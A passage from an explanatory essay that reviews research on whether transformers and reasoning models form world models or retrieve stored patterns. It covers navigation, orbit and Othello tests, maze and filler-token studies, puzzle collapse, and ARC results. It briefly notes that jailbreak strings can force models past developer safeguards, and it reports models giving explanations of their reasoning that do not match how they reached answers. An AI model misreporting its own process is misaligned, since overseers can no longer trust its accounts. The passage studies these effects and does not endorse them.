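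They proposed two stricter tests, which they call compression and distinction. To pass the compression test, a network with an accurate world model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. To pass the distinction test, it should allow some continuation after one sequence that it rejects after another if the two lead to different situations.

Vafa and his co-authors applied the tests to three transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. One network was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths computed with some noise in the street lengths, and one on random walks. All three produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and 97% of the routes from the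 shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

The networks did much worse on compression. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so a few random errors could not explain the first map's flaws.

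They then forced the networks to take detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-path network's choices with random turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 99% of the time. Its training data already included many random turns, so detours were more like the routes it was trained on.

As the stored-template reading would predict, the networks learned to produce good routes without learning one consistent map, and they failed when forced off the routes they had learned.

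Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same kinds of network and found that the strange map had a different cause, at least for the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they placed a taxi one move from its goal and edited the activations to represent another intersection next to the goal, from which a different move was needed. The network then chose the move for the edited position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections.

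The network also tracks the direction of the goal, using something like a compass. When the researchers removed this compass, the taxi still made legal moves but could rarely reach distant destinations. Making legal moves and heading toward the goal therefore depend on different parts of the network.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to errors in locating the taxi on the map. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in activations with only 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can dominate, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Such mistakes were more likely in the tests because the destinations were typically 32 moves away, while the training routes started 9 moves from their goals.

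They tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of ordinary routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the taxi therefore explains some of the failures, but about three quarters of the detour failures remained.

The two networks trained on shortest paths differ from the others. In the table below, the detour and compression scores come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two columns from Beckmann and colleagues.

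| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Compression (1 is perfect) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Streets correctly encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The original researchers' probe had identified the right intersection more than 90% of the time for all three networks. The two studies used different probing methods and counted different things, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of probe. By the later measure, the networks trained on shortest paths lack a usable map, so the original conclusion still holds for them. The shape of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers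 Learn Compact World Models* reports large gains on the taxi task from a deeper, narrower network with about as many parameters.

That 2025 paper also tested only trips that required planning no further ahead than the training routes did, so that a poor score would reflect the map rather than the length of the trip.

The random-walk network might also use its map for more than wandering. Beckmann and his co-authors found a single direction in its activations that they could turn up or down to make the taxi wander or head almost straight for its goal. Its map is therefore good enough to support direct routes, which were rare in its training data. But the researchers produced this behaviour by changing the activations, and random walks contain some direct stretches, so Chollet could reasonably say that the network had stored both ways of moving.

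These results would be easier for Kambhampati to explain. The network has an accurate map but still makes an illegal move on 8.5% of long trips, whereas a conventional route planner with an accurate map never proposes a street that doesn't exist.

### Using a world model for a new task

A world model would be much stronger evidence against the stored-template reading if a network could use it for tasks that its training never included. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation had this kind of generality, since it applied to falling objects and tides as well as the planetary positions that Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted.

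Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further on 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and it found a different formula for each of the five samples. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered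 Newton's law every time.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The force depends on the planet's own mass, which a network can hardly work out from positions alone because that mass barely affects the orbit. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the positions do reveal.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely reason. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't compute distances accurately. When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, it represented the shapes of the ellipses almost perfectly. When they also limited it to the two most recent positions, its activations encoded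 the force almost perfectly.

These results show that the earlier failure came partly from the researchers' setup and is not a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law requires no more, so they supplied part of the discovery. Their networks also predicted orbits better with a long history and a Kepler-like representation, which suggests that training for prediction alone favours whatever predicts best, whether or not it is the underlying law. The study relied on probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

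Vafa et al. (2025) ran a related test on Othello. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1 and trained networks further on a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should then give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. Learning the game had not made the network more likely to use the board for a new task.

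When they trained a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board often matched those on the real one. They conclude that such networks tend to group positions by which moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, but that network had an accurate map. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't show that a map is missing. They think the grouping even helps, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm.

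These findings are compatible if the Othello network represents the board and uses that representation for the task it was trained on, but doesn't readily use it for another. The stored-template reading predicts that pattern. If the network had learned a new board task from a handful of examples, that would have been evidence against the reading, because the network would have been using its knowledge of the game in a way its training had not prepared it for.

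### Places, dates and objects in language models

Each of these networks learned a single domain, usually one small enough that researchers knew every correct answer. Language models trained on general text also represent features of the world. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures and events, from the activations of Llama 2 models.

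The map result is weaker evidence against retrieval than the Othello result, because a model could form a map of real places without reasoning about them. Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, and a model could derive their rough positions from these associations, much as word2vec placed related words close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model can form a map of a branching network of points by memorizing pairs of neighbours. A model could also have stored the coordinates of real places as facts, so these probes don't test whether it can track a new situation.

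Tracking objects through a story is a better test. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas further trained two language models on short texts in which the state of things changes from sentence to sentence. They used probes to find information about the current state in the models' activations, which Kenneth Li and colleagues, in their Othello paper, describe as at least weakly encoded. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that larger language models could learn from a prompt how direction words apply to an invented grid and then handle grids with other layouts. Retrieving stored text can't explain either result, but a general procedure for following changes or directions could.

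General models also fail the tests that the taxi networks failed. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two different sets of clues leave the same seatings possible, the same further clues should be acceptable after both. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this compression test, where 1 is perfect, so it could solve the puzzles without consistently representing which seatings the clues still allowed.

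The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models have world models but that "They aren't master world models." He describes them as abstracted hypotheses about parts of the world that help a model decide what to write, and he thinks they work alongside shallower rules. His view fits GPT-4's results better than the claim that it has a full model of the situation or the claim that it has none. Work by Michael Lepori and others in 2026, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, also supports his view. They found that language models can build a representation from material in the prompt and still fail to use it when a task calls for it.

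Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways. A model that lists all six arrangements and crosses out the ones that conflict with each new clue doesn't have to keep them in its activations, so GPT-4's score on the seating test is poor evidence about models that write at length before they answer.

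## Reasoning models and the text they write before answering

Kambhampati's argument from computation has less force against reasoning models, which can write more before answering a harder question. His group has since proposed explanations of how training improves these models and what the intermediate text does for them. In both, the models are still mostly retrieving.

### Compiling a checker into the model

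Kambhampati and colleagues describe training as compiling reasoning into retrieval. They say each round makes the model more likely to produce a right answer without the checking program's help. They link the idea to a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that intelligence consists of moving the test half of generate-and-test into the generate half.

The process needs some early successes. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is below 0.01%, and training on that problem alone would achieve almost nothing. Developers can work up to harder problems gradually. For example, a model may often multiply three-digit numbers correctly but hardly ever four-digit ones. Once training has made it reliable at three digits, it may get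 four digits right often enough for the checker to find examples to train on.

Kambhampati and colleagues think this repetition is necessary because a model trained on problems of one size quickly gets worse as problems get larger. Each round lengthens what they call the inference horizon, roughly the largest problem size at which the model's guesses are still good. Distillation, in which developers train another model on the checked solutions, can lengthen it again.

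If training only makes correct guesses more frequent, an ordinary model should catch up with a reasoning model when it gets enough tries. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, giving both the same total number of tokens and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The ordinary models did about as well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models were ahead on a harder 2024 competition, further ahead on its 2025 edition, and ahead on medium-sized puzzles. The MATH-500 result is what one would expect under the compilation account. The other results don't refute that account, because an ordinary model that succeeds once in a million attempts would also fail within any realistic token budget.

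### Text as a prompt

On this account, the intermediate text is an addition to the prompt that the model writes for itself. If T is the task, the assumption is that for some added text A

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

and that training makes the model likelier to write such an A. Nothing in the formula requires A to describe a calculation, or even to make sense. Kambhampati and colleagues point to research on jailbreaks, in which strings of characters that mean nothing to people can make a model give answers its developers tried to prevent. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they suggest that the text may bring a problem "closer to its training distribution".

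Suppose a model is asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. It might first write "48 + 24", which turns a story it has never seen into a sum like thousands in its training data. It could then finish by recall. But choosing a useful rewriting is a large part of solving a problem, so defenders of the approximate retrieval view also have to explain how the model makes that choice. The proposed explanation is that attempts with useful rewritings led to correct answers more often, so training made such rewritings more likely.

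In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues left open whether reasoning models go beyond approximate retrieval. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that retrieval was Kambhampati's working hypothesis, though he didn't regard the case as closed. He placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared the text they write before answering to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter as long as they help one remember. He also thought that most of the time the models probably don't learn the algorithm for a task.

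There is some evidence that writing helps models remember. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) examines how often frontier models reproduce values from datasets of molecular properties to three figures. On the datasets that models commonly retrieved, the rate generally rose with the number of intermediate tokens. Models retrieved one dataset, QM7, only in a few cases and at high reasoning settings. The mechanism is not established, and looking up a measured value is a task that calls for retrieval. The finding makes Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling more plausible for facts, but it does not bear on problems that call for a procedure.

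### Mazes with the wrong working

Nobody can easily check whether thirty pages of a large model's English amount to valid reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a study from Kambhampati's group, therefore used a task whose working can be checked. It trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters each, from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The text before each answer was a record of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The record gives every such operation, so a program can replay it and flag any illegal one.

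The researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes, each paired with its own working, and others on the same mazes, each paired with the working for a different maze. They then gave both groups reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

| Training and test mazes | Record in training | Correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid records among correct paths, before and after |
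|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Right maze | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Without loops | Wrong maze | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| With loops | Right maze | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
| With loops | Wrong maze | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

A model trained only on answers found a correct path in just 10% of the mazes without loops, so training on records from the wrong mazes helped a great deal. In mazes with loops, nearly a fifth of the correct paths followed an invalid record even when the model had trained on the right records, and more than half did after reinforcement learning. The validity test is strict, since one illegal operation among thousands of tokens fails an otherwise sound record. The swapped records are stronger evidence because they had nothing to do with the maze.

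When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as they swapped a larger share. They concluded that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to follow the record or to ignore its content, but has trouble when the record is right for some mazes and wrong for others.

There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible mazes without loops, so a model that solves five in six new ones must work out the paths rather than remember them. If the intermediate text describes a different maze, the model must do that work in its activations while it writes the text and the answer. The result is therefore evidence against reading the intermediate text as a report of how the model found the path, and also against the view that the model retrieves stored text.

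Valmeekam and colleagues also answer the objection that reasoning models can give harder problems more computation. They measured difficulty by the length of the true A* record. A model wrote longer records for harder mazes when the mazes were like those in training (rank correlation 0.98), but on an unfamiliar kind of maze the length of its records was almost unrelated to difficulty (0.02). Much larger models, however, wrote more as Apple's puzzles grew, up to the point where they began to fail.

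### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, removed the words altogether. Their main task is to decide whether any three groups in a list of digit groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each total. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) both add up to 10. A list of twelve groups has 220 possible triples.

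A transformer with 34 million parameters got 66% right on lists of twelve when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% when it produced a row of dots first. On a related task, it scored 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps. Dots help because the network computes new activations for every token, whatever the token is. It can add one pair of groups at each dot, look for a third group that completes the triple, and collect the results at the end. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers let the final layer use more of the dots.

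The models learned this only when their training included written solutions that split the task into independent pieces, each of which could be computed at a dot. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%. When the written solutions had steps that depended on earlier steps, as most human reasoning does, eight of nine training runs gave no benefit. Two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it.

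Pfau and colleagues also report that, in theory, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that break into parts it can work on in parallel, and that a realistic number of dots does not remove this limit. Written steps can let it solve problems where each step needs the result of the last, such as tracing connections through a network of any size. So when a reasoning model solves long problems of this kind, its text must be carrying information from one step to the next. Kambhampati's remark that the words barely matter can't hold for such problems, although the information need not be in a form that a reader would understand.

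### Steps that change nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that 30% to 60% of the steps are idle in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, which they have since updated with newer models. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a model's text, made the model answer right after that step, and measured how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the preceding text intact and once with the numbers there altered too, then averaged the two changes. If the average was no more than half a percentage point, they counted the step as idle, or decorative.

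On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of the decorative steps, a model appeared to check its own work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's text did little harm, while removing the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced its accuracy.

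The measure probably undercounts groundwork. A model made to answer after the third of forty steps may give the right answer almost no probability whether or not that step is intact, so the step scores low even if the solution needs it later. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation. The pruning experiment partly addresses this concern, since removing groundwork that mattered should have had a noticeable effect. But the remaining steps may restate the results of the removed ones.

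Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller Nemotron model on its own pruned texts. It used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and kept its accuracy of 88%. (Their abstract calls this a 66% reduction, but the figures give a third.) A model can evidently do without much of what it writes, but some steps clearly matter a great deal, and a theory that treats the text as mumbling has to explain those too.

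### Puzzles that outgrow the model

*The Illusion of Thinking* is the best-known evidence for a limited horizon. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

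The accuracy of every model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. Near that size the models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and models began to fail at eight, which takes 255. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this study had exposed the inference horizon.

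Besides a horizon, another possible explanation is that small mistakes add up, as they do in shift ciphers. A model that follows the right procedure but gets 0.5% of its moves wrong would complete 31 moves without error 86% of the time, 255 moves 28% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than 1% of the time. That would look like a collapse, and supplying the algorithm wouldn't help a model that already had it. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but made more than 100 correct moves with ten.

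River Crossing gives better support to the approximate retrieval view. Claude failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggest that larger versions are scarce on the web, so they rarely appeared in the models' training data. Familiarity therefore seems to matter across puzzles, but within each puzzle, accuracy falls as the number of moves grows. Chollet's claim that success has nothing to do with complexity explains the differences between puzzles but not the decline within each one, unless he counts long solutions as unfamiliar.

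*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that one of its authors says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that the study mistook limits on output length for limits on reasoning. If a move takes ten tokens to write, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Output limits could therefore explain failures on the largest towers, but not at eight disks, where the list of moves would take about 2,600 tokens. The reply also objects that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. No more than five pairs can cross in a boat for three, so a model isn't at fault for failing with six, but the models also failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The reply is right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and the Apple researchers themselves warn against using it to compare different puzzles.

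Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article includes no test of his claim. The nearest evidence is a study by Corrêa and his colleagues, in which newer models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps for freshly generated planning problems. The study used different puzzles, so it doesn't replace a rerun of Apple's tests, but it makes a fixed limit of a few hundred moves hard to defend.

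### From unreliable words to retrieval

Even if all these findings held for the largest models, they would show only that the text need not describe how a model reaches its answer. Kambhampati's group words this point carefully in the position paper, which says that intermediate tokens "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning". One good example is enough to prove that, and the swapped mazes provide one. The claim that the underlying process is retrieval needs separate evidence.

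Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the answer to an addition problem but gave a wrong explanation of how it had done so. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give mistaken accounts of what caused their judgements, but this isn't taken to show that all those judgements were retrieved.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a rival explanation to retrieval. A language model keeps no memory between tokens apart from the text so far, so a long computation has to store its progress there. On this view, the tokens hold intermediate results without describing them, as the beads of an abacus do. Reading them as English may be misleading, even though the model may depend on them. This explanation fits the steps that Zhao and colleagues found to matter, and the theoretical limit on dots, at least as well as retrieval does.

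To separate the two explanations, researchers could change an intermediate result in the text and see whether the final answer changes to match. If they change a running total from 57 to 67, a model that computes with the text should give an answer that is ten too high. A model that uses the text only as a cue for recall should give either its original answer or one unrelated to the edit.

### What the extended view forbids

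The account's most definite prediction is about the horizon. A model trained on problems up to a certain size should fail soon after that size, even with room to write. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with a maze model trained on 50,000 problems whose A* records ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. As a rough comparison, the last column below uses the accuracy within the trained range to estimate accuracy at the middle of each other range, assuming that every token carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake.

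| Length of the A* record | Correct paths | Expected if mistakes were equally likely at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 92% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (trained range) | 67.8% | 68% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 52% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 48% |

Accuracy beyond the trained range fell much faster than simple mistakes would explain. The model also did worse than expected on short mazes, which should be easy. Both results support the claim that a model's success depends on how similar a problem is to its training data, and the tests could have contradicted that claim.

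The idea of a horizon is much harder to apply to commercial models, because outsiders don't know what problem sizes they were trained on. If a new model solves the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks, a defender of the retrieval view can say that its horizon has moved. Quanta Magazine describes newer models as having pushed the horizon further, though unevenly. Unless someone states the horizon before the test, a defender can use it to explain away any success, just as they can by saying "the template must have been in the data". A fair test would be to train an open model with a checker on problems up to a stated size, then give it problems five or ten times as large, with enough tokens to write out every step. Reliable success on the larger problems would refute the claim that training compiles only a limited range of guesses.

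A defender could still reply that the model had compiled the whole algorithm and was now retrieving it. But a compiled program does the same calculation as its source code, and nobody says that it merely recalls the results. If a model could apply a compiled procedure to problems of any length, this reply would describe how the model learned to reason and give no grounds for denying that it does.

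Kambhampati could still demand a guarantee. His advice to check a model's output with a separate program would be sound even for a model with a very long horizon. It would also apply to people, whose proofs and programs need checking for the same reason.

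## Predictions made in advance and their outcomes, 2023 to 2026

Chollet gave critics more to check than Kambhampati did. He published the ARC puzzles in 2019, before large language models were well known, and told Patel in June 2024 how he expected the models to do on them.

### How an ARC puzzle works

The puzzle below is invented but follows the ARC format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and fill in the last grid.

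```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
0 3 0      0 0 0      5 0 0      0 0 0      0 4 0      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      2 0 0  ->  5 0 0      0 6 0  ->  ? ? ?
8 0 0      8 3 0      0 0 0      2 0 0      0 0 1      ? ? ?
```

Every coloured cell falls until it reaches the floor or lands on another cell. In the test grid, the 4 and the 6 each drop one row and the 1 stays where it is. From top to bottom, the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 4 0 and 0 6 1. A few lines of Python could do this. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours. People see them as pictures, while language models usually receive rows of digits like these.

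Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles by hand and tried to give each its own rule, so that no solver could have stored the solution in advance. He concluded that language models fail on new puzzles because the puzzles are unfamiliar, while some people suggested that the models fail only because they can't read grids. Chollet told Patel that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles easily solves small variations of them, so it can read the grids and store the solution programs.

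He published 800 of the puzzles and held back 200. Half of the 200 form a private set for contest entries, which run on the organizers' machines without internet access. The other half form a semi-private set for commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so a developer could in principle keep the questions.

ARC was always an imperfect test of novelty. Chollet acknowledged to Patel that some puzzles resemble each other and that others may resemble material online. Programs that tried combinations of ready-made grid operations eventually solved up to half of the puzzles. This makes the early failure of language models more striking, since on Chollet's account they had plenty of reusable operations but could not combine them.

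### From 5% to 87.5% in six months

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. When Patel asked whether the biggest model would reach 80% within a year, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical". Knoop expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for years.

Patel also passed on a forecast from friends who were optimistic about language models. They expected developers to use reinforcement learning to reward written reasoning that ended in the right answer, and thought this would be fairly straightforward work over the next couple of years. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

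The friends were right. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the organization behind Chollet and Knoop's contest, announced results for o3-preview, an early version of o1's successor, o3. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize later estimated that the first setting cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. With only 100 puzzles, the higher score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which puts it a little over two standard errors above 80%.

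Chollet had said in advance that he wouldn't credit a model trained on puzzles meant to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. That was far fewer than the millions he had warned about, and he had told Patel that some training on core knowledge was acceptable. But when ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested, as ARC Prize noted.

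In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough that "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", meaning the inability to recombine knowledge while answering. In January 2025 he added on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI showed some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but gave little indication of how much.

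He still described ordinary language models as fetching stored vector programs and running them. He thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of thought, each a program written in English, presumably using a second model to judge which was best. He said this account of o3 was speculation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was mistaken and suggested that o3 might be a single language model producing text in the usual way.

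According to the published token counts, o3-preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt on the semi-private puzzles in both the cheaper and the more expensive setting. On the public evaluation puzzles, it used about 46,000 per attempt in the cheaper setting and 23,000 in the expensive one. The extra money therefore paid for more attempts, not longer ones. We would expect this if OpenAI ran the same model many times and took the most common answer, but the totals can't show what happened within an attempt.

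Whether Chollet's forecast failed depends on what kind of system o3 was, which is disputed. If o3 was a language model that developers had trained further, it did what he doubted a language model would do, and in half the time. If it was a search program with a language model inside it, its score didn't count against his doubt about language models, and he had named this kind of system as the way forward. But he classified o3 that way only after he saw its score.

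### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised doubts the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She had liked ARC because it was meant to be solvable without training on such puzzles, using only a few examples of each and little computing. The best entries in the 2024 contest, which scored about 55%, had already broken these conditions by training on extra puzzles or retraining on each test puzzle. The expensive o3 run used over 1,000 attempts per puzzle.

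Her main question was whether o3 had found rules that would work in similar cases. She recalled a network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks. The network scored very highly until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had learned which actions went with which arrangements of pixels, not what a paddle or a ball was.

She and her colleagues then looked for the same weakness in reasoning models, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each about one idea, such as inside and outside. GPT-4 had solved 25% of these puzzles in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). The released version of o3 solved 77.1% when given the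 grids as digits, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt.

The researchers also asked each model to state its rule. One puzzle shows a row of colours, written as numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 7 and 8 for the row 3 3 8 1 1. For 7 2 5, the correct answer is 2, but Claude's rule gives 5. This rule still gave the right answer on the actual puzzle, so a tester who looked only at answers would have missed the difference.

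About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap could be smaller, because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People also saw pictures without numbers for the colours, so they could not have used the order of the digits. A model may not have found its answer using the rule it stated, although the rule and the answer agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

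Quanta Magazine cited this study as evidence that reasoning models can pass such tests with shortcuts, but using a shortcut isn't the same as retrieval. Nobody is likely to have stored a program that returns the second smallest of the least common values. Claude seems to have assembled it from familiar operations to fit a few examples, which Chollet said language models could not do. The study is better evidence that models choose rules people wouldn't, and that their success may not extend to new cases.

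A small test by Beger and colleagues bears more directly on the retrieval question. They replaced the digits 0 to 9 in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored substantially lower with the symbols than with the digits on the public evaluation sets of both ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC test, since renamed) and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. They ran each version only twice and consider the result preliminary. The symbols may also have been harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC.

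The study also shows that Chollet was right about the input format in another exchange from the 2024 interview. Patel had suggested that models able to see images would do much better on ARC, and Chollet had answered that small grids are easy to read as text. When o3 received pictures of the ConceptARC grids, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could also run Python programs. The failures with pictures are little evidence about reasoning, though, since the models often stated the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) tested models that accept images on similar puzzles and found that about 80% of the failures came from errors of perception.

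Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a generator for such puzzles and built 1,600 new ones, each with ten test inputs instead of the usual few. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. They take this as a sign of inconsistency, but it is also far more than the roughly 1% expected if a model had an independent 63.5% chance on each input. The models therefore seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly working one, or none, for many others.

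They also compared the models' activations on different puzzles. Puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes were very different, but not much by ideas such as inside and outside. This fits Chollet's picture of a store of reusable operations, but it doesn't show whether a model combines them in new ways. All the models were open, and most were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

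### ARC-AGI-2

Work on a second version of ARC began in 2022, and Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that it was coming, so he didn't create it in response to o3's result. In December 2024 he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it, even with a lot of computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presented the new puzzles in May 2025, and o3 scored about 3%. The forecast was right, but not very risky, because ARC Prize already had early test results when he made it.

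The puzzles have the same format but are harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training. On average, about three quarters of the people who tried a puzzle got it right. Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95%. These figures don't test that prediction, because the volunteers were ordinary people.

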